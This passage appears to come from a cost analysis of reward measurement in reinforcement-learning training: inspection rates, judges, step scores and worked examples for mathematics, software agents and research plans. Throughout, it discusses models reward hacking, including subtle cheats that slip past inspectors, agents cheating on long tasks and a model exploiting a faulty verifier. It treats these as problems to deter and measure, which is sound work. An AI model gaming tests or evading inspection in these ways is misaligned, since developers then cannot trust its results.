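The detection rate d may fall during training, because cheats that inspectors miss are still rewarded. Suppose half of the cheats are crude, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are subtle, with a 30% chance. The average is 60%, so for q = 0.4 and L = 5 the table gives an inspection rate of one sixth of the passes. At that rate, crude cheating earns 0.1 on average, honest work 0.4 and subtle cheating 0.7. Training would replace crude cheats with subtle ones, and the developer could mistake the drop in detected cheats for success. To remove the advantage of subtle cheating, the developer has to inspect a third of the passes. If d drops below (1 − q)/(1 + L), cheating earns more than honest work even if the developer inspects every pass.

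Inspectors also accuse honest attempts. If they wrongly flag a share f of the honest passes they inspect, the required inspection rate becomes

$$p \ge \frac{1-q}{(1+L)(d-qf)}$$

With f = 10%, this raises the minimum inspection rate in the example only from 16.7% to 17.9%. At that minimum, the average reward for honest work falls by about 11%, whatever the value of L. But the false accusations may fall more on some methods than others. If the inspector always flags one valid but unusual method, successful attempts that use it earn −0.07 on average, slightly worse than failing, so training would discourage it.

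Duncan and Nolan (2017) reach a related conclusion about lending in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*. When borrowers and lenders may disagree over what an inspection found, the best contracts limit penalties and avoid random monitoring. An AI developer can instead get further opinions before imposing a penalty.

### Buying evidence until it is clear enough

Georgiadis and Szentes work out how an employer should monitor and pay a worker when signals about the worker's effort arrive one at a time, each at the same price. The employer keeps a running score, which is the evidence so far minus what the desired effort would have produced on average. The employer stops monitoring when the score reaches an upper or lower threshold. The worker gets a basic wage in both cases, plus a fixed bonus if the score reached the upper threshold. This may explain why many firms pay a single bonus instead of adjusting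 pay to every detail of performance.

The expected cost of monitoring equals the variance of the final score. Let the thresholds be A below zero and B above it. If the worker makes the desired effort, the score averages zero, so it ends at B with probability A/(A + B). The variance is then

$$\frac{A}{A+B}B^2+\frac{B}{A+B}A^2 = AB$$

Doubling both thresholds therefore quadruples the expected cost.

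The two-threshold result holds only if the worker dislikes risk enough. If the worker is more tolerant of risk, the employer can keep saving money by making bonuses larger and rarer, as the customer can in *Clause for Concern*. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that two thresholds are best for training a model, but stopping early can still save money on inspections.

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on an attempt 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. The majority of five verdicts is wrong 5.8% of the time. If the developer instead stops as soon as one verdict leads by two, the error rate is 5.9%, but the average number of verdicts falls to 2.9. Clear cases need only two verdicts, which leaves more of the budget for doubtful ones.

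A single check is better when it is conclusive, as a proof checker's is, or when waiting for more verdicts would delay training. Repeated verdicts also lose their value if the judge makes the same mistake every time. A judge that can't detect a particular kind of cheating would approve it twice in a row, which would end the inspection.

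## Three training jobs worked through with numbers

The cost rule adds the cost of generating and measuring attempts to the loss from rewarding the wrong thing. The table lists the inputs for three jobs, and (a) marks any figure that is wholly or partly assumed. The jobs differ most in the price of an outcome check, which ranges from almost nothing to $100,000.

| Input | Competition mathematics | Software agent | Research plans |
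|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per attempt | 20 (a) | 100 (a) | 10 |
| Generating an attempt | 0.25 cents (a) | $7.50 | 1 cent (a) |
| Outcome check | Almost nothing | $1.56 (a) | $100,000 (a) |
| Step check | 0.028 cents (a) | 3 cents (a) | 0.1 cents (a) |
| Attempts with an outcome reward | 5 million (a) | 64,000 (a) | 50,000 (a) |
| r | 2 | 1.5 (a) | 1 (a) |
| Distortion loss | $0 to $84,000 (a) | $16,000 to $1 million (a) | $0 to $1 million (a) |

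### Competition mathematics with an answer key

At $1 per million tokens, writing a 1,000-token attempt costs 0.1 cents, but updating the model adds to that. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that updates took 61% of training time when they rewarded only final answers, which brings the total to about 0.25 cents. Checking the answer adds little. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), computing rewards by simple comparison with a reference lengthened each training step by about 0.7%.

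With 5 million attempts, roughly as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the outcome reward costs $12,500. That sum is realistic. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports about 8,000 GPU-hours for training a 14-billion-parameter model until it stopped improving, which would cost about $16,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

Suppose step scores halve the number of attempts to 2.5 million. A judge that reasons about all 20 steps adds 0.56 cents per attempt, bringing the cost of each attempt to 0.81 cents and the total to $20,250. Monte Carlo labels with eight continuations per step would raise the total to about $196,000. If only the answers matter, the developer should use the answer key.

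Singh and colleagues compared the two rewards using equal amounts of computing. For the Monte Carlo reward, they cut each attempt at five points and sampled four continuations from each point, which took 91% of the tokens generated. The same number of tokens allowed 584 updates with the outcome reward but only 50 with the Monte Carlo reward. As a result, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 14.3 percentage points less accurate when trained with the Monte Carlo reward than with the outcome reward.

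Token counts overstate the compute a Monte Carlo update needs, because the algorithm never trains on the continuations. The update used nearly 12 times as many tokens as an ordinary one but took only about 3.8 times as much GPU time. In a test of the gradients, however, it was worth only 1.56 ordinary updates, and at equal GPU time the outcome reward still led by 7.8 points. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap at equal tokens to 6.8 points.

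Choosing better problems helped more. When Singh and colleagues trained on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time, two of six models reached the usual final accuracy in 13 to 15% less training time. The other four showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems. A better learning rate helped nearly as much.

A ready-made PRM is harder to rule out. A reward model lengthened training steps by 8.3% in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, so a PRM with the same overhead would break even at an r of about 1.08. A short trial at equal GPU time would show whether it reaches that. Paying people $270,000 for step labels is easier to rule out. Even if the resulting PRM halved the attempts, it would save about $5,700 per run, so recovering the cost would take about 47 runs.

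The choice also changes if people will read the working. Suppose pupils use a million of the model's solutions, and each one with faulty working costs $1 in confusion and correction. Suppose also that rewarding steps lowers the share of solutions with faulty working by 8.4 percentage points, the gap Uesato and colleagues found between the purest versions of the two methods. Training with the answer key would then save $7,750 but add $84,000 in costs from faulty working.

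### A software agent that works for hours

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected each attempt at a programming task to reach about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, one attempt costs $7.50 and 64 attempts cost $480. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks and has an interest in high estimates, but current prices for long attempts are often higher.

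Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, report that a task with its grader usually costs $200 to $2,000. If a task costs $1,000, half of it for the tests, and the model attempts it 64 times in each of five training runs, the tests cost $500/320 = $1.56 per attempt. Running them costs far less. Epoch AI got through all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on one 32-core machine, which at an assumed $2 an hour is less than half a cent per problem.

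Monte Carlo labels are too expensive here, since eight continuations from each of 100 steps would cost about $2,970 per attempt. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends asking a judge about partial attempts when complete ones are expensive. The judge can read the attempt for $1.50 if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, as in the prices listed in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Writing 1,000 tokens about each step costs another $1.50, for a total of $3.

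This estimate of the distortion loss keeps the earlier figures of 100,000 uses and $20 for each bad result, but counts only results that appear successful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. At a rate of 16%, the loss is $320,000, compared with $16,000 at Gray Swan's rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. If half of the passing work is unusable, roughly the share METR (2026) found when open-source maintainers reviewed agents' patches, the loss is $1 million.

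The table uses an assumed cheating rate of 16% of these results with tests alone, and 6.4% with tests and a judge. With a judge alone, nobody runs the programs, and the assumed share of bad programs is 25%. The training cost includes $100,000 for the tests where the developer uses them, but excludes the rest of the task price, which the developer pays under every option.

| What the developer measures | Attempts | Cost of training | Distortion loss | Total |
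|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 64,000 | $580,000 | $320,000 | $900,000 |
| Steps only | 42,667 | $448,000 | $500,000 | $948,000 |
| Tests, plus steps in half the passes | 64,000 | $618,400 | $128,000 | $746,400 |
| Tests and all steps | 42,667 | $548,000 | $128,000 | $676,000 |

Checking only the steps makes training the agent cheapest but costs the most overall. It would be the best choice only if fewer than about 11% of the programs were bad. On these figures, the developer should pay for both measurements.

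If r is below about 1.3, inspecting half of the passing attempts is cheaper than scoring every attempt. The experiments with agents gave values of r both above and below 1.3. Step scores should save more on hard tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. But at a success rate of 1 in 64, all 64 attempts fail 37% of the time, and with an outcome reward, the $480 spent on them is then wasted.

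Better tests may be worth buying too. Doubling the $500 spent on each task's tests would add $100,000 per run and pay for itself if it prevented bad work in 5% of the results. Predicting results early is another possibility. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) puts the one-off cost of building a rubric for this purpose at

$$k\,C_{\text{roll}} + m\,k\,C_{\text{judge}}$$

where k is the number of past attempts, m is here the number of passes over them, and the two C terms are the costs of one attempt and one judging pass. With 1,000 attempts and three passes at $3, this comes to $16,500. If the predictions let the developer abandon failing attempts early, they only have to save 3.4% of the $480,000 spent on generation.

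### Research plans whose results arrive a year later

If carrying out a plan costs $100,000 and takes a year, measuring the results of 50,000 plans would cost $5 billion. A hundred updates would take a century, because each would have to wait a year for results. The developer therefore has to judge plans before they are carried out, which is called foresight approval.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract research goals from 6,872 machine learning papers, along with ten requirements per goal that a good plan should meet. A frozen copy of the model being trained graded each plan, and the reward was the share of requirements it met. For 100 goals, experts compared plans from before and after training, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements.

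Three experts spent 45 minutes each on every pair of plans, or a little over an hour of expert time per plan. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time costs $112.50 per plan. The table assumes that the model grades a plan for 1 cent, that extracting each goal and its rubric costs 50 cents, and that a laboratory will spend $10 million carrying out 100 of the trained model's plans. It also assumes that 2% of this money is wasted if a model graded the plans in training, and 1% if experts did.

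| Who judges the plans | Cost of training | Distortion loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $5.6 million | $100,000 | $5.7 million |
| Model with rubrics | $4,400 | $200,000 | $204,400 |

The model is the better choice, but its grades need checking. When three leading models graded the plans as a jury, their agreement with the experts was only 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 225 hours of expert comparisons would cost $22,500, five times as much as the training, but would pay for themselves by preventing 0.23% of the research budget from being wasted.

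### When no measurement is worth buying

Now suppose a foundation wants a model to propose disease-prevention trials that cost $5 million each and take five years. It expects better proposals to be worth $10 million. Experts approve 60% of the trials that would succeed and 50% of those that would fail, so J is only 0.1.

The number of attempts grows roughly with 1/J², so training would need 100 times as many proposals. Paying experts to read 5 million of them would cost $563 million, and running the trials would cost far more.

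A model could grade the proposals for $50,000, but nobody would know whether its grades were related to success. Distinguishing a J of 0.1 from zero takes about 385 successful trials and 385 failed ones, which would cost $3.9 billion to run. Past trials could replace some of these, though their results may be in the grader's training data. Using an untested grader is risky, because in one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than it was before training.

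The foundation shouldn't use any of these measurements to train a model to predict success. It could train one on a narrower task that experts can check, such as choosing a large enough sample.

### Where each choice flips

The next table varies one input at a time and shows the value at which another option becomes cheaper, with the current value in brackets. For mathematics, the other option is a judge that scores the steps. The harm figures assume a million solutions in mathematics and 100,000 results in software.

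| Input | Mathematics: answer key | Software: tests and all steps | Research plans: model with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a step check | Judge, below 0.0125 cents (0.028) | Inspect half the passes, above 5.4 cents (3) | Experts, below $2.08 a plan ($112.50) |
| Correct work rejected by the verifier | Judge, above 25% (about 0%) | Steps only, above 25% (about 0%) | Not applicable |
| Cost of generating an attempt | Judge, above 0.56 cents (0.25) | Inspect half the passes, below $4.20 ($7.50) | No change |
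| Harm from undetected bad work | Judge, above 9 cents a solution (0) | Steps only, below $5.40 a result ($20) | Experts, if plans guide over $562 million of research ($10 million) |

The cost of an agent's attempt is especially uncertain. Redwood Research published an estimate of 10 cents to $1 for a long attempt, which would make inspecting half the passes the better choice. A reader objected that this was 10 or 100 times too low. Claude Fable 5.2 costs an average of $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports an estimated $50 for a run of 5 hours 18 minutes. At those prices, saving attempts matters more, so the developer should score every step.

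Verifier error can also cross the threshold. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject 7 to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, but 42 to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. A developer moving from mathematics to science should therefore recalculate the checker's cost. Repairing the checker will often cost less than switching to step checks.

The 25% thresholds apply only to random errors. In an experiment on simple arithmetic tasks, researchers made the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. Preventing the collapse required a trustworthy check at every second update.

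### Signs that a choice has gone wrong

Reviewers may start rejecting work that passes the tests. METR had four maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged, so METR adjusted for that rate and still found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' passing patches. Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests' false-positive rate was higher than it looked. Others worked but were badly written. Better tests won't fix bad writing, so the developer should include it in the distortion loss and estimate the cost of a code review.

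The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions, although METR found this problem in only 1 of the 27 issues it checked.

Step scores may rise without any improvement in independent results. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the model's grades for its own plans kept improving, but after about 120 updates a stronger model's grades began to diverge from them. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The researchers used the version from update 100. A developer who sees this divergence should stop paying for updates and compare the price of a stronger grader with the distortion it would prevent. An overall score can hide the problem. Experts generally preferred the trained model's plans but judged them more feasible than the original model's plans only 36%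 of the time.

Attempts that get longer without getting more accurate are a warning sign. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer in early experiments, because a longer plan is more likely to mention each requirement and model judges tend to score longer answers higher. They capped the final plan at 750 words but didn't limit the model's thinking. Longer attempts cost more to generate and to read, so the developer should recalculate both costs and test accuracy at a fixed length.

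Finally, inspectors may report less cheating while independent audits find as much as before. Published audits of hacking tasks show how much the measured rate can depend on the auditor. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, whereas earlier audits of similar tasks found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. These audits covered different models and counted different things, so better detection explains only part of the gap.

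The developer should recalculate the detection rate. Suppose an audit finds cheating in 10% of attempts, and inspectors looking at the same attempts used to flag 6% but now flag 2%. Their detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time and the penalty for cheating equals the reward for success, deterrence requires a detection rate of at least 30%. Even inspecting every pass would no longer be enough, so the developer needs a better inspector. Gupta and Joshi describe an inexpensive improvement: showing a model ten attempts together. This raised its detection score from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1, though it still missed most of the subtler cheats.
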